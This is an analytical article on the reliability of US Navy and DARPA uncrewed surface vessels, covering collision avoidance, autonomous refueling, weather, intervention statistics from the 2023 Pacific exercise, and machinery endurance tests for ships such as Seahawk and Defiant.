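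A vessel anchoring in an open roadstead can't get help from a pier crew, as it can when docking. DARPA's log of the Defiant trials includes dockings, harbor passages and refueling, but no anchoring.

### Straits, harbor channels and fishing fleets

In a narrow channel, the COLREGs require a vessel to keep as near as is safe to the edge on its starboard side. This keeps oncoming ships apart but puts each of them close to a bank. Water speeds up as it passes between the hull and the bank, and its pressure falls. The stern is drawn toward the bank, and the bow swings toward the middle of the channel and oncoming traffic. The helmsman has to hold steady rudder toward the bank to keep the ship straight.

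Shallow water beneath the hull has a related effect called squat, which makes a ship sink deeper the faster it moves. To estimate the sinkage in meters, a rule of thumb from the naval architect C. B. Barrass multiplies the square of the speed in knots by the block coefficient (the fraction of a box around the underwater hull that the hull fills), then divides by 100 in open water or 50 in a confined channel. At 10 knots, a slender hull with a coefficient of 0.5 would sink half a meter in open water and a full meter in a confined channel. At 5 knots it would sink a quarter as much.

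Slowing down reduces both squat and bank suction, but it also weakens the rudder and makes the ship take up more width in a crosscurrent. Choosing the speed takes judgment, but an optimizing program can handle this trade-off well if it has accurate data on depths and currents and a good model of its own ship. The task also requires no manual work, so these effects of the water alone probably won't keep straits reserved for people.

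Working with other people is the larger difficulty. In many ports a pilot, a mariner with local knowledge, comes aboard to direct the ship. The pilot needs a ladder, someone to rig it, and a bridge to stand on. A tug needs a line made fast to the ship and an agreed set of orders. Traffic controllers and other captains call on the radio and expect a prompt answer. They may ask, for example, whether the ship can wait for a tanker to clear the bend. A remote supervisor could answer if the link carries the local radio channel.

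The Navy made its strongest claims about Apalachicola. Tim Roberts, a program manager, said it would be the first fully operational US naval ship with autonomy, able to operate by itself in a commercial traffic lane. He made this prediction before the trials at night, in bad weather and in different sea states, when the Navy described its work so far as groundwork for avoiding other vessels and complying with the COLREGs.

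A fishing fleet is harder to navigate through than a shipping lane because the boats don't keep to set routes. Suppose boats are working a mile apart across the ship's route. Even a ship passing midway between two of them would come within half a mile of each, so software that requires a closest point of approach of at least 1 mile would reject every gap. It could go around the whole fleet, stop, or relax the limit. An officer would probably check which way the boats are towing, slow down, pass behind them, and perhaps call one on the radio. The ship also has to avoid the nets, which don't show on radar and may stretch hundreds of meters behind a trawler. Better sensors and software could improve the choice of gap, but if a net winds around the propeller, someone, probably a diver, would have to clear it by hand.

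### Refueling at sea

Warships usually refuel by what the U.S. Department of War's *Fueling the Fight* calls connected replenishment, in which fuel passes along lines between ships sailing side by side. The procedure is routine for ships with full crews. For example, the oiler USNS Kanawha carried out 113 replenishments in a 204-day deployment.

The danger is suction between the hulls. The water between the ships speeds up, as it would in a narrow channel, and its pressure falls. If the ships are moving at 12 knots and the gap makes the water flow past them 5% faster, the pressure drops by about 2 kilopascals, equal to a weight of 200 kilograms on every square meter of hull. This figure is rough because real flow around a hull is uneven. High pressure near each bow also pushes the ships apart at some stages of the approach and turns them toward each other at others. The helmsman makes constant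 small corrections, and a steering failure can cause a collision within seconds.

In the astern method, the receiving ship follows the supplier and takes a hose trailed from the supplier's stern. There is little sideways suction, and the receiving ship can drop back if something goes wrong. It still has to match the supplier's speed closely. A difference of half a knot changes the gap by 15 meters a minute, enough to strain the hose or make the receiving ship run over it.

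Seahawk has refueled this way at least twice in 2026. In April it took some 2,600 liters of diesel from the oiler USNS Guadalupe off Southern California through a series of lines and hoses, according to Defence Technology Review's *USVs ideal to ‘shadow’ foreign warships* (2026). The magazine wrote that this was "thought to be" the first underway refueling of a USV. That is doubtful, or depends on a narrow definition. A Navy photograph in DefenseScoop's *Cadre of advanced Navy robo-ships transit the Pacific* (2023) shows Ranger, which had a crew, in a replenishment at sea with the supply ship USNS Charles Drew in September 2023, although the caption does not specify whether the ships transferred fuel or cargo.

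On September 11, 2026, the destroyer USS Chafee refueled Seahawk. *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the operation required putting people aboard Seahawk. Neither Barrett nor Defence Technology Review reports who or what steered Seahawk while the hose was connected. It may have been someone in its pilot house, an operator on another ship, or the software. The two events therefore show that Seahawk can take fuel at sea with people aboard to help, but they don't show that it can keep station behind another ship by itself.

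How often people would have to board Seahawk to refuel it depends on its speed. Its range is 10,000 nautical miles. If that is for a cruising speed of about 12 knots, the ship could go nearly five weeks between refuelings. But fuel used per mile rises roughly with the square of speed, so at 20 knots the range would fall to about 3,600 miles, which the ship would cover in a little over a week. Captain Garrett Miller, whose command runs these ships, said that Seahawk had to keep up with a carrier strike group and "can't be an anchor", according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment*. A ship that keeps up with a carrier may need a boarding party every week or two.

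### Taking the hands out of refueling

The boarding party is there to connect the hose. A photograph by Guage (2026), in *USS Gridley Conducts Replenishment-at-Sea*, shows how this is ordinarily done on a destroyer, with one sailor fastening the span wire, the cable from which the hose hangs, while another watches out for his safety. DARPA's *Automated fueling-at-sea test completed for unmanned surface vehicle program* (2024) notes that even for a short visit, designers must make the whole ship safe for people.

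DARPA's alternative keeps the usual procedure but moves all the handwork to the supplying ship. In the first test at sea, in December 2024, Mariner acted as the oiler and Ranger carried the receiving equipment intended for Defiant. A light line went across, a probe on the end of the hose followed it and locked into place, and Mariner pumped water instead of fuel. Both ships had people aboard, but those on Ranger only watched. In September 2025 the team repeated the procedure with Defiant itself, again pumping water, with nobody aboard Defiant. DARPA has not published how long that connection held or how rough the sea was.

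The Navy tried a different device in August 2026. The training support vessel USNS Vindicator towed a robotic connector that captured a small USV called the T38, fueled it and released it. *Naval Warfare Center Showcases Unmanned Refueling at Sea* (2026), a Navy article in Seapower, reports about 100 connections over a few days and a total of 400 gallons of fuel. That many connections are better evidence of reliability than a single success, at least for the connector.

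In this case it is clearer who steered, though the accounts conflict. A person seems to have driven the boat while the robot made the connection. The T38's maker called the event the first fully autonomous refueling of a USV at sea, according to WorkBoat, but the Navy's article describes the T38 as remotely controlled. The head of the connector's manufacturer spoke of moving from a remotely operated process to an autonomous one, and a Navy official named a fully autonomous demonstration as the next milestone. The same official wanted to shorten the delay in the control link. Delay matters at this range because a boat closing on the connector at 2 knots moves about a meter for every second that a correction arrives late.

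Together, these tests have removed the need for people to handle refueling equipment on the receiving ship in favorable conditions. The supplying ship still uses people, and there seems to be little urgency to replace them, since an oiler has a crew anyway. The method still has to be tested with real fuel, with a large ship steering itself, and in waves.

### Heavy seas

Bad weather, which Small did not list, makes every task on his list harder. Daley said that at home the prototypes don't go to sea in bad weather, because the Navy can reschedule a test. On the Pacific crossing they had to keep going through typhoon season, and his team planned around the storms with forecasts from the Joint Typhoon Warning Center, as any warship would.

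Avoiding a storm is mostly a matter of planning, which people ashore can do. Handling the ship in large waves requires quicker decisions. One danger is that when a ship runs at nearly the speed of waves coming from behind, a wave can pick it up and carry it along. The rudder then has little effect, and the ship may swing broadside to the waves, which sailors call broaching, and roll over. IMO guidance for masters puts the threshold speed for this danger, in knots, at 1.8 times the square root of the ship's length in meters when the waves come from directly astern. That is about 14 knots for Ranger and 11.5 for Sea Hunter, well within the normal speeds of such ships. The remedy is to slow down or change course early, and software could follow that rule at least as well as a tired officer. A ship without people can also tolerate motion that would injure a crew.

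Before Defiant's long voyage, DARPA's program manager, Greg Avicola, said that the ship, as designed, could operate in sea state 5, with waves of roughly 2.5 to 4 meters, "with no degradation" and survive much higher seas. Working close to another ship in such seas is harder. In 2012, the U.S. Navy described about 60 robotic refueling attempts in a wave simulator, where the highest waves were a little over three feet (about 1 meter).

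Weather also limits when people can board. DARPA calls transferring people to a USV in rough seas or high winds risky and sometimes dangerous. A ship without berths depends on these transfers, so in a gale it may have to wait for someone to connect a hose or free a fouled propeller, and its fuel has to last until the sea calms.

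## How often did people step in when prototypes crossed the Pacific?

The fullest public record of people stepping in on large USVs appears to come from Integrated Battle Problem 23.2, an exercise that ran from August 7, 2023 to January 15, 2024 and sent Mariner, Ranger, Sea Hunter and Seahawk across the Pacific. According to U.S. 3rd Fleet's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024), the four ships traveled a combined 46,651 nautical miles, "navigated primarily by autonomous systems". They also worked with the Japanese and Australian navies and an American carrier strike group.

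Commander Daley says in Navy Times' *US Navy's four unmanned ships return from Pacific deployment* (2024) that the ships spent up to 50 days at a time at sea, "almost exclusively" in autonomous mode. DefenseScoop reports that he and a small crew came home with the two larger ships.

The exercise was realistic but loosely controlled. The ships met whatever traffic and weather happened to be there, and the fleet also wanted to practice using them alongside crewed warships. People steered in and out of port, so the results cover only the open sea. The results also reflect the combined performance of the software and a vessel master, because a master who disliked what the software was doing could stop it before anything went wrong.

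Most of the numbers come from briefings in January and April 2024 by Captain Scot Searles, who then managed the Navy's unmanned maritime programs. He gave totals and rates, but the journalists who reported them don't always agree on what he counted.

### 183 encounters with other ships

Searles counted 183 encounters to which the COLREGs applied. He says in DefenseScoop's *Navy pursuing fixes for robo-ships after observing ‘inappropriate’ interactions at sea* that the software acted "exactly as everyone expected" in more than 80% of them. He called about half of the rest "questionable" and 14 "inappropriate". These rough percentages imply about 14 to 22 questionable encounters.

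In a questionable encounter, the ship followed the rules and kept clear, but in a way the officers hadn't expected. Searles compared this to driving behind an unmanned car that brakes hard for something only it has detected. CHIRP, a confidential reporting program for seafarers, published a merchant ship's account of a similar surprise involving a different uncrewed vessel. The merchant crew reasonably thought the vessel was drifting. It would have passed 0.2 nautical miles to starboard, so they turned to port to widen the gap. The uncrewed vessel then sped up to about 5 knots and started across their bow, and they had to turn again at once.

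The 14 inappropriate encounters seem to have had several causes. In one, something blocked an antenna and left the ship with a blind spot. The vessel master watched another ship go into the blind spot, and when it came out the software was, in his opinion, too slow to react. In another case, rough seas led the ships to take up a particular heading. On that heading their sensors reported more and more false contacts, and the software made more and more maneuvers to avoid them. Sometimes a ship had trouble getting back to its assigned area, or to its position relative to another ship. (Searles also put station keeping on his list of things the ships had done successfully, so this fault presumably came and went.)

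Heavy rain had the same effect, because it made waves and clouds look solid to the sensors. The software also sometimes failed to match camera data with radar data. The Navy was developing two optical systems to help, and hoped to be testing both at sea by the end of 2024.

Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues note in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* that the COLREGs are open to some interpretation, so all of these grades depend on someone's judgment. Searles did not say who graded the encounters or what separated a questionable maneuver from an inappropriate one. A stricter panel might have moved a few encounters from questionable to inappropriate. He also gave no figure for human officers. The same graders would surely have marked some of 183 encounters with a lieutenant in charge as inappropriate too, and without that number it is hard to say whether 14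 is a lot.

### What 14 out of 183 can tell

Fourteen of 183 encounters is 7.7%. Chance can noticeably affect a count this small. Wilson's formula, which works well for small percentages, gives a 95% interval of 4.6% to 12.4%, so the record is compatible with software that mishandles anywhere from about one encounter in 20 to about one in eight.

That calculation assumes the encounters were independent, which they probably weren't. One blocked antenna or stretch of rough water can cause problems in several encounters in a row, and ships running similar software may repeat the same mistake. If this clustering made the 183 encounters equivalent to only half as many independent ones, the interval would widen to about 4% to 15%.

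The encounters were also infrequent, averaging one for every 255 miles sailed, or about one a day for each ship at 10 or 11 knots. A ship in a busy strait might have ten in a day. Again assuming independence, if it had a 7.7% chance of mishandling each one, it would have a 55% chance of mishandling at least one. Traffic is also harder to handle in a strait than in mid-ocean, so the rate there may be higher than 7.7%.

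Searles gave no passing distances, so the 7.7% figure can't be read as a rate of near misses. A ship that turned late for a contact 5 miles away might have earned the same grade as one that turned late at half a mile. He also didn't say how many of the 14 encounters ended with a master taking over.

### 157 interventions

The exercise produced 157 interventions. *SAS 2024*, Valenti's account of the April briefing, defines an intervention as the crew stopping the ship because of a problem on board. Searles classed 109 of them as unrelated to autonomy. Some of these involved communications and command equipment the Navy had supplied. For example, a crew member might have to reload the cryptographic keys that protect the radio link, or restore the link after its two ends fell out of sync. Others were for convenience, such as when an operator wanted to go faster or slower than the speed the software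 had set.

The 109 don't show whether the software can steer, but they matter in judging how often the ship needed a person aboard. According to DefenseScoop, someone on the ship had to troubleshoot the equipment faults, and a ship with nobody aboard would have had to do without the link or wait for a visit. In the convenience cases, an operator elsewhere could have ordered the change of speed. Searles counted both kinds together, so the number of times the ship needed a person aboard could be anywhere from 48 to nearly 157.

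*Damn the Facts* (2024), an anonymous post on the blog Navy Matters, counts all 157 interventions and argues that their causes don't matter. That is too strict when a captain intervened only to arrive sooner. But counting the lost radio links is reasonable if the Navy means to leave the ship alone for weeks.

Searles called the other 48 "interventions of concern", but published breakdowns of them conflict. DefenseScoop lists 17 for sensing and perception, nine for maneuvering decisions and 11 for machinery, with weather and other causes making up the rest. Valenti instead includes the nine maneuvering cases in the 17. *Stormy seas* (Valenti, 2024), a second article on the same briefing, adds three cases due to weather and three that nobody could categorize. These figures total 43 if the nine are separate and 34 if they belong to the 17, which leaves either five or 14 of the 48 interventions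 unaccounted for.

Searles also said that vessel masters disabled the autonomy 13 times, but it is unclear whether those 13 are among the 157. He said that fewer than half reflected actual concerns. That agrees with StrategyPage's *Surface Forces* (2024), a secondhand account that attributes six of the 13 to how the autonomy was controlling the ship and the other seven to rough seas or masters' suspicions that some system was about to fail.

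### The hours don't match

In January Searles said that an intervention of concern had happened about once every 42 hours, and remarked that "your unmanned ship still needs a human every two days". In April he said that an intervention of any kind had happened once every 28 hours. These rates are inconsistent if they cover the same hours, because there were more than three times as many interventions of any kind as interventions of concern, but the April rate is only about 1.5 times the January rate.

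Multiplying each count by the interval he gave for it produces the number of hours he must have been using.

| Rate that Searles gave | Count it appears to use | Total hours implied |
|---|---|---|
| Any intervention, every 28 hours | 157 | 4,396 |
| Machinery, every 17 days | 11 | 4,488 |
| Intervention of concern, every 42 hours | 48 | 2,016 |
| Master disables the autonomy, every 8 days | 13 | 2,496 |
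| Perception or maneuvering, every 4 days | 26 (17 + 9) | 2,496 |
| The same in good weather, every 12 days | 9 | 2,592 |

The counts in the last two rows are a guess, because Searles did not say which interventions he included. They closely match his rates if the 17 and the nine are separate groups.

The total for all four ships is probably about 4,400 hours, because the shorter totals imply implausible speeds. The ships would have averaged 10.6 knots if they covered 46,651 miles in 4,396 hours. That is a sensible cruising speed, close to the roughly 10 knots implied by Searles's totals for two years of testing, nearly 10,000 hours and more than 100,000 miles. They would have needed to average nearly 19 knots to cover the same distance in 2,496 hours, or 23 knots in 2,016 hours, which is hard to believe of four test ships on a five-month cruise. The shorter totals may leave out some ships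 or some of the time.

Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy* offers a possible clue by attributing the 13 disablings to the Overlord ships alone. Two ships at sea for 52 days each would total 2,496 hours. That wouldn't account for the 2,016, however, and Valenti quotes Searles as referring to "the prototype vessels" in general.

The choice of total hours changes the rate by a factor of about two. Over 4,396 hours, the 48 interventions of concern average one every 92 hours, or nearly four days, and the 157 interventions of all kinds average one every 28 hours. Over 2,016 hours, the averages are one every 42 hours and one every 13 hours. Searles's January rate for interventions of concern and his April rate for all interventions can't both be right if they describe the same ships over the same period. Quoting the two rates together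 implies that two in three interventions were of concern, but by his own counts fewer than one in three were.

Some of the counts are also too small to support a precise rate. If the nine maneuvering interventions occurred over 4,396 hours, there was one every 20 days. But the true average over that many hours could be anywhere from about four to 17, so the long-run rate might be anywhere from one every 11 days to one every 45.

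### Does bad weather count?

Searles attributed some of the interventions to caution. "Human captains can be over-cautious", he told the April audience before giving the number of times masters had disabled the autonomy. He was probably right about some cases, but nobody can tell from the counts how many. The Navy could find out by simulating what the software would have done next, starting from the positions recorded when a master stepped in.

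Weather affects the numbers more. Searles said people had to step in because of the autonomy once every four days, but only about once every 12 days in good weather, when the ships weren't chasing false contacts. He used the 12-day figure as his measure of the autonomy's reliability. Valenti objected that the Pacific and the Atlantic are both rough, and asked whether the Navy planned to use the ships only in "a calm bay somewhere where the sun always shines". On that view, the rate is once every four days, "because bad weather counts", and masters who stepped in were doing their job.

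An engineer needs to know whether a ship turned for no reason because the software chose badly or because the radar showed a ship that didn't exist. The second problem requires a better sensor, and rewriting the steering program wouldn't help. Valenti reports that industry experts also expect such systems probably won't sail beyond sea state 3, in which crests begin to break and scattered whitecaps appear. But many of those experts say current software has trouble telling whitecaps from obstacles, so the problem starts within that limit. DARPA's Defiant is meant to work in sea state 5.

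Valenti has the better argument on whether people can leave the ship. A ship with nobody aboard still has to rely on its sensors in the rain, and if it fails, which component was at fault makes no difference to other ships. The COLREGs also contain no exemption for ships with poor radar pictures.

The 12-day figure may also be too high for good weather. If Searles divided all the hours by the nine maneuvering interventions, as the table suggests, then the calculation leaves out bad-weather interventions but includes bad-weather hours. If a third of the hours were rough and all nine interventions happened in calm weather, the good-weather rate would be one every eight days.

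Even by the favorable figures, the ships needed people too often for a long unattended voyage. At the rates Searles used in April, one autonomy intervention every 12 days and one machinery intervention every 17, a ship would need a person about once a week. If interventions came at random at that combined rate, its chance of going 30 days without one would be about 1.4%. That calculation leaves out rain, rough seas and the radio link.

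### What hours without a collision can prove

Searles said in April that the vessels had operated autonomously for nearly 10,000 hours over two years without "a single collision (real or simulated)". Valenti doesn't explain "simulated", which may refer to tests with virtual ships. The record is good, but it is weaker evidence than 10,000 hours might suggest.

Suppose collisions happen at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of having none in N hours is then e^(−λN), which is about 5% when λN is 3. A rate above 3/N would make a clean record even less likely, so after N hours without a collision we can rule out such a rate with 95% confidence, but we can't rule out a lower one. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

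When N is 10,000, the limit is one collision every 3,333 hours, or about 139 days of continuous sailing. The true rate is probably far lower, but these hours alone aren't enough to show that. The table gives the collision-free hours needed to rule out lower rates, and how long the 30 ships the Navy ordered in September 2026 would take to log them if each spent half the year under way.

| Collision rate to rule out | Hours needed with no collision | Time for 30 ships |
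|---|---|---|
| One per 3,333 hours | 10,000 | 4 weeks |
| One per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 12 weeks |
| One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 2.3 years |
| One per million hours | 3 million | 23 years |

A single collision along the way would raise the hours needed by more than half. Finding that a new version of the software behaves differently would do the same, because hours sailed with the old version would then be weak evidence about the new one. The Navy plans to keep changing the software, and Searles said his team learned what to correct from the 14 bad encounters.

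More hours at sea would not solve two further problems. The first is that the ships spent most of their hours in empty water, where a ship with no collision avoidance at all would have been safe. Counting encounters is more informative, but 183 encounters without a collision rule out only a rate above 1.6%, or one collision in 61 encounters. The second is that each ship had a master aboard, and a ship with a competent person who can take over within seconds ought to have no collisions, however good or bad its software is. The public figures don't show whether one of the nine maneuvering interventions prevented a collision that the software alone would have had.

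Announcements since 2024 have added miles and hours but no count of interventions. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*, from September 2026, repeats a claim by Leidos, the company behind the two smaller ships, that its autonomous vessels and software have logged 14,000 hours and 200,000 nautical miles of "safe autonomous operation" in more than a decade. If "safe" means without a collision, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one collision every 4,667 hours. Leidos also says that Sea Hunter traveled autonomously for more than 2,000 miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego after the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise. The number of times someone stepped in on the way would be more useful, but the article doesn't give it. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* doesn't give a figure for Seahawk either,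 which sailed with the Theodore Roosevelt group in October 2026.

Since hours at sea accumulate slowly, a navy would need other evidence before it removed the crew, such as staged encounters and large numbers of simulated ones. It would also need to decide what counts as passing. In 2022 Costello and Xu pointed out that the US Navy had no approved process for certifying that an autonomous USV could do the work of a qualified commanding officer and crew.

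Improvements in the software are also hard to measure at sea. If the Navy corrected its software, repeated the voyage, met another 183 ships and found seven inappropriate encounters instead of 14, the drop could be chance, because two voyages with identical software would differ by at least that much more than one time in ten. To have a good chance of detecting a real halving of the failure rate, the Navy would need about 570 encounters with each version, or three Pacific deployments before the change and three after it.

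## What else are people aboard for, and can it be done from a distance?

Software that handled every encounter perfectly would have prevented perhaps one in six of the interventions on the 2023 Pacific voyages, because most involved radios, machinery or operators who wanted a different speed. Steering occupies only a few people on any warship. Kevin Knowles, who led work on USVs at the defense company Northrop Grumman, estimated that about a third of a destroyer's 300 sailors keep the ship itself running (Burgess, 2021, *Reliability Most Challenging Aspect of Large, Medium USV Designs*).

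Knowles thought industry could solve autonomy and that reliability was the harder problem. His company was offering mission systems, not engines, so he had some reason to sound confident about software. But DARPA reached a similar view while building Defiant and calls reliability without people aboard "the new hardest problem".

### Work that has nothing to do with steering

Engineers on a crewed ship walk through the machinery spaces around the clock, reading gauges, cleaning filters, topping up oil and noticing things that no gauge measures. *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* (Panter and Falcone, 2022) gives as examples an odd noise, and water or grit in the oil at levels within the permitted limits. Falcone was then chief engineer of a US littoral combat ship. A sensor can measure many of these things, often better than a person can, but only if the designer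 thought to install one in the right place.

The crew also looks after the radios. A secure link needs matching cryptographic keys at both ends, and the keys expire. A command center can send new ones over the air, and in 2022 developers were working on devices that would change keys automatically. But a new key can fail to load, or a change of power supply can force the ship to load one at an awkward moment. Someone aboard can then load the key by hand, while a remote operator needs a second working link to repair the first.

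People may also be aboard to guard the ship, which the military calls "force protection". Knowles expected this to be the job of most people on an optionally crewed ship. In August 2022 an Iranian naval vessel took a small American drone boat in tow in the Persian Gulf, and released it after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. A large USV would be more valuable to capture, and Panter and Falcone warn that an enemy could use its equipment to penetrate the fleet's networks. Guards could resist boarders, though they could also become hostages. An operator ashore can sound an alarm, erase the keys and order full speed, but can't physically remove boarders. DARPA lists resistance to tampering among Defiant's intended advantages, and a ship without a bridge has no wheel for boarders to take.

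Payloads, meaning the sensors, weapons or cargo that a ship carries for its mission, seem easier to tend from a distance. MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026) describes a five-day run by Pioneer, a small British USV, in June 2026. ACUA Ocean controlled the boat from Plymouth while a second firm operated its radio direction-finder from a site near Cheltenham, and nobody touched the boat for more than 100 hours. It stayed within 20 nautical miles of shore, where a repair visit would have been easy. Still, operating a sensor mostly means sending commands and reading data, so the operator's location matters little unless something needs physical repair, such as a loose cable.

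### Why machinery may be harder than navigation

Engineers can correct a fault in navigation software once and copy the correction to every ship. But each pump, hose and bearing on each ship wears separately, and someone usually has to repair it by hand.

A ship also has a great many parts that can fail. If it depends on 200 parts, each with a 99.9% chance of lasting 30 days, the chance that all of them last that long is about 82%. At a constant failure rate, that falls to 55% over 90 days and 9% over a year. A crew can fix many of these failures in an hour by fitting a spare, so a crewed ship can put to sea with parts that would be too unreliable for an unmanned one.

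The usual answer is redundancy. *ONR*, a GlobalSecurity page with an early Office of Naval Research specification for a large USV, calls for duplicate main engines, propulsion gears and generators to limit the effect of any single failure. It also calls for 30 days, and ideally 90, without any maintenance by people, even a job as small as switching to a clean oil strainer. Duplicate engines work well on a ship because the power it needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so with half its power it can in principle still make nearly 80% of its full speed.

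Redundancy helps less when one cause can stop both engines. Suppose each of two engines has a 10% chance of failing within a month. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. If one failure in ten comes from something they share, such as dirty fuel or a blocked cooling-water intake, the chance rises to about 1.8%. Adding a third engine could not bring the chance of losing them all below 1%, because the shared cause would stop that one too.

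An unmanned ship also has to detect a fault before it can switch to the spare. More sensors catch more faults but also produce more false alarms. If a ship has 500 sensors and each gives one false alarm a year, there will be more than one a day. An engineer aboard can check the engine, but a remote supervisor may have to risk either shutting down a healthy engine or letting a damaged one run.

Mayflower, an experimental research vessel backed by IBM, had trouble of this kind on both its attempts to cross the Atlantic. Panter and Falcone report that the first attempt ended when a metal coupling on its generator failed. On the second, in 2022, it completed the 3,500-mile voyage and its sensors and navigation software worked flawlessly, but it had a problem with electrical power. People ashore were monitoring it constantly and caught both faults before they became catastrophic. This supports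 remote supervision, though Mayflower was a civilian vessel and was free to transmit all day.

### Congress's 720-hour test

Congress shared these worries, and its defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 required the Navy to test engines before developing the Large USV. An engine or generator had to run for 720 hours (30 days) without human intervention or any preventive or corrective maintenance. *U.S. Navy Successfully Completes Large Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Milestone* (2023), from NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships, reports that the first to pass was a 1,550-kilowatt Caterpillar diesel generator, tested in Virginia after 100 hours of preliminary running.

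Five more teams had passed by December 2024, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024). They used Caterpillar, Cummins and MTU machines, including several main propulsion diesels. The last test, in Utah, ran from June 19 to September 5, eleven weeks for a 30-day run. Setup and preliminary running would account for some of the extra time, but the Navy did not explain the rest.

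The Navy concluded that propulsion systems were mature enough to power an unmanned ship for 30 days. The tests support a weaker claim. An engine that fails on average once in 720 hours would pass such a test 37% of the time, if its failures come at random. Even if the six runs are pooled, as though all the machines were alike, the 4,320 hours without a failure only rule out an average of more than one failure every 1,440 hours, by the rule of three. An engine at that limit would have roughly a 40% chance of failing in a given month. The true rate may be much lower, but showing that would take more or longer runs.

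The tests also took place on land, where an engine isn't exposed to rolling, salt air or seaweed. At the Pacific rate of one machinery intervention every 17 days, a ship would have about a one-in-six chance of going 30 days without one. The prototypes were test ships, though, and a ship built for long voyages ought to need fewer interventions.

In December 2025 Congress replaced the 2021 rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, every contract to build medium or large USVs must now include a 720-hour demonstration. The demonstration covers the propulsion system, including its fuel and lubricating oil, and the equipment that generates and distributes electricity. The builder may still run it on land, provided the systems are representative of those on the ship. Until the Secretary certifies that the demonstration succeeded, the Navy may not accept delivery or pay most contractors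 more than 80% of the price. The rule seems to cover the 30 ships that the Navy ordered in September 2026.

Congress's list does not include steering gear, computers, radios or the cooling of electronics. A ship whose engines ran for 720 hours could meet the requirement even if it lost communications in the second week because a network cabinet overheated.

### How an automated engine room can hide a fault

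Panter and Falcone's argument is mostly about these omitted systems. Computers on an unmanned ship monitor the generators and cooling pumps, but those computers also need electricity and cooling. If weeds partly block the cooling-water intake on a crewed ship, someone sees the pressure change and clears the intake. With no one aboard to do this, the flow drops and the room with the network equipment warms up. A server slows down or shuts off, and the control program loses some of the readings it needs to identify the problem. The program may then put more load on a pump that is already strained. A circuit card that works loose in rough seas could start a similar chain of failures.

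The two writers conclude that, with equipment of equal quality, an unmanned ship's chance of survival falls faster over time at sea than a crewed ship's. Either its systems fail sooner or it has to report faults by radio, which an enemy can use to find it. This also makes the ship hard to position, because it has to stay far enough from crewed warships that its transmissions don't expose them, but near enough for them to repair it, or sink it before someone else takes it.

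The reasoning is sound, but the article gives no failure rates, and its conclusion holds only if crewed and uncrewed vessels have the same equipment. A designer who leaves out bunks, passages and a galley can use the space and money for a third generator, or for a second cooling system with its own intake. Sensors also monitor machinery continuously, whereas an engineer may pass a pump once an hour. The disagreement is over whether extra machinery and sensors can make up for not having a person aboard who notices the unexpected, and only long voyages can settle that.

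Knowles suggested sending "fly-away" repair teams to ships that break down. The engineers wouldn't have to live aboard, but they would have to reach the ship and board it. A helicopter from a warship can reach a vessel perhaps 200 miles away. In its specification, the Office of Naval Research asked designers how people could board in sea state 5, so it had evidently recognized that boarding would be difficult.

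### Defiant, a ship with no place for a mechanic

In 2020 DARPA hired seven contractors for the first phase of the program that produced Defiant. Naval Technology describes studies of hull designs without crew spaces, ships maintained entirely at a depot, and software that monitors the ship's condition and adapts to failures. The ship is meant to carry enough spare capacity that broken equipment can wait until port for repair. DARPA wants yards that serve yachts and tugs to be able to do that work.

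The finished ship displaces 240 metric tons unloaded and can carry up to 60 tons. Its top speed is about 20 knots and its range is 7,000 nautical miles. If it covered that range over 90 days, it would average about 3 knots, and over a year, less than 1 knot. DARPA's goal of a year at sea would therefore require refueling several times or drifting for much of the year.

In April 2025 Ryan Maatta, an engineering manager at Serco, the main contractor, told TWZ (2025) that Defiant would go on its long endurance trial "if everything goes well". The ship left Port Angeles, Washington, on September 4 and reached Port Hueneme, California, on September 8, after covering more than 1,100 nautical miles at an average of about 9 knots. After the docking and refueling tests there, it sailed another 1,000 miles and arrived at Long Beach at the end of the month. Over the winter it underwent engineering changes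 "to improve reliability and robustness", and it returned to the water in February 2026. When DARPA's log ends on March 27, Defiant is in final acceptance trials of its navigation and machinery-control software.

The log contains no voyage lasting months and no count of faults. The table compares the longest run in the log with the various targets and with an eight-day mission by the T38, the type of small USV the Navy used in its robotic refueling tests.

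| Target or result | Days without people |
|---|---|
| Design goal for Defiant, according to DARPA | Up to 365 |
| Office of Naval Research specification | 30, ideally 90 |
| Engine and generator test required by Congress | 30 |
| T38 mission off California | 8 |
| Defiant's first ocean passage | 5 |

MarineLink's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore* gives the T38 maker's own account of the voyage. The boat had no escort, averaged just over 4 knots and met waves of up to 10 feet. For two of the eight days, some 400 miles offshore, it deliberately ran on one engine at a time, which suggests it could have kept going if the other had failed. But a 38-foot boat has much less machinery than a ship, and eight days is about a quarter of what Congress requires of the engines alone.

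DARPA is still changing Defiant's electrical plant. In May 2026 Hyliion received a contract to test four 200-kilowatt generators of a new type aboard, so that the ship could lose one and keep most of its power. In November Arc announced that it would supply the power management system. In Seapower's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), Arc promises equipment that recovers from faults by itself, and remote startup of high-voltage systems, "a process that once required a technician". The statement gives Defiant's endurance as up to 90 days, not a year.

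An experimental ship should go through changes like these, but they mean that in late 2026 the strongest test of the no-people approach was a five-day passage, made before the winter's repairs and with a different power system from the one the ship is getting. Defiant may well prove reliable, but DARPA has not yet reported a voyage long enough to show it.

### Can someone ashore replace the navigator?

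Navigation looks easier to move ashore than maintenance because it mostly requires information and judgment. The delay in the link matters little on the open ocean. A signal relayed by a high-orbit satellite takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator, and an order takes as long to reach the ship. In that half second, a ship at 15 knots moves less than 4 meters, which is trivial when the other vessel is 6 miles away. The delay does matter when the ship is within 6 meters of a pier.

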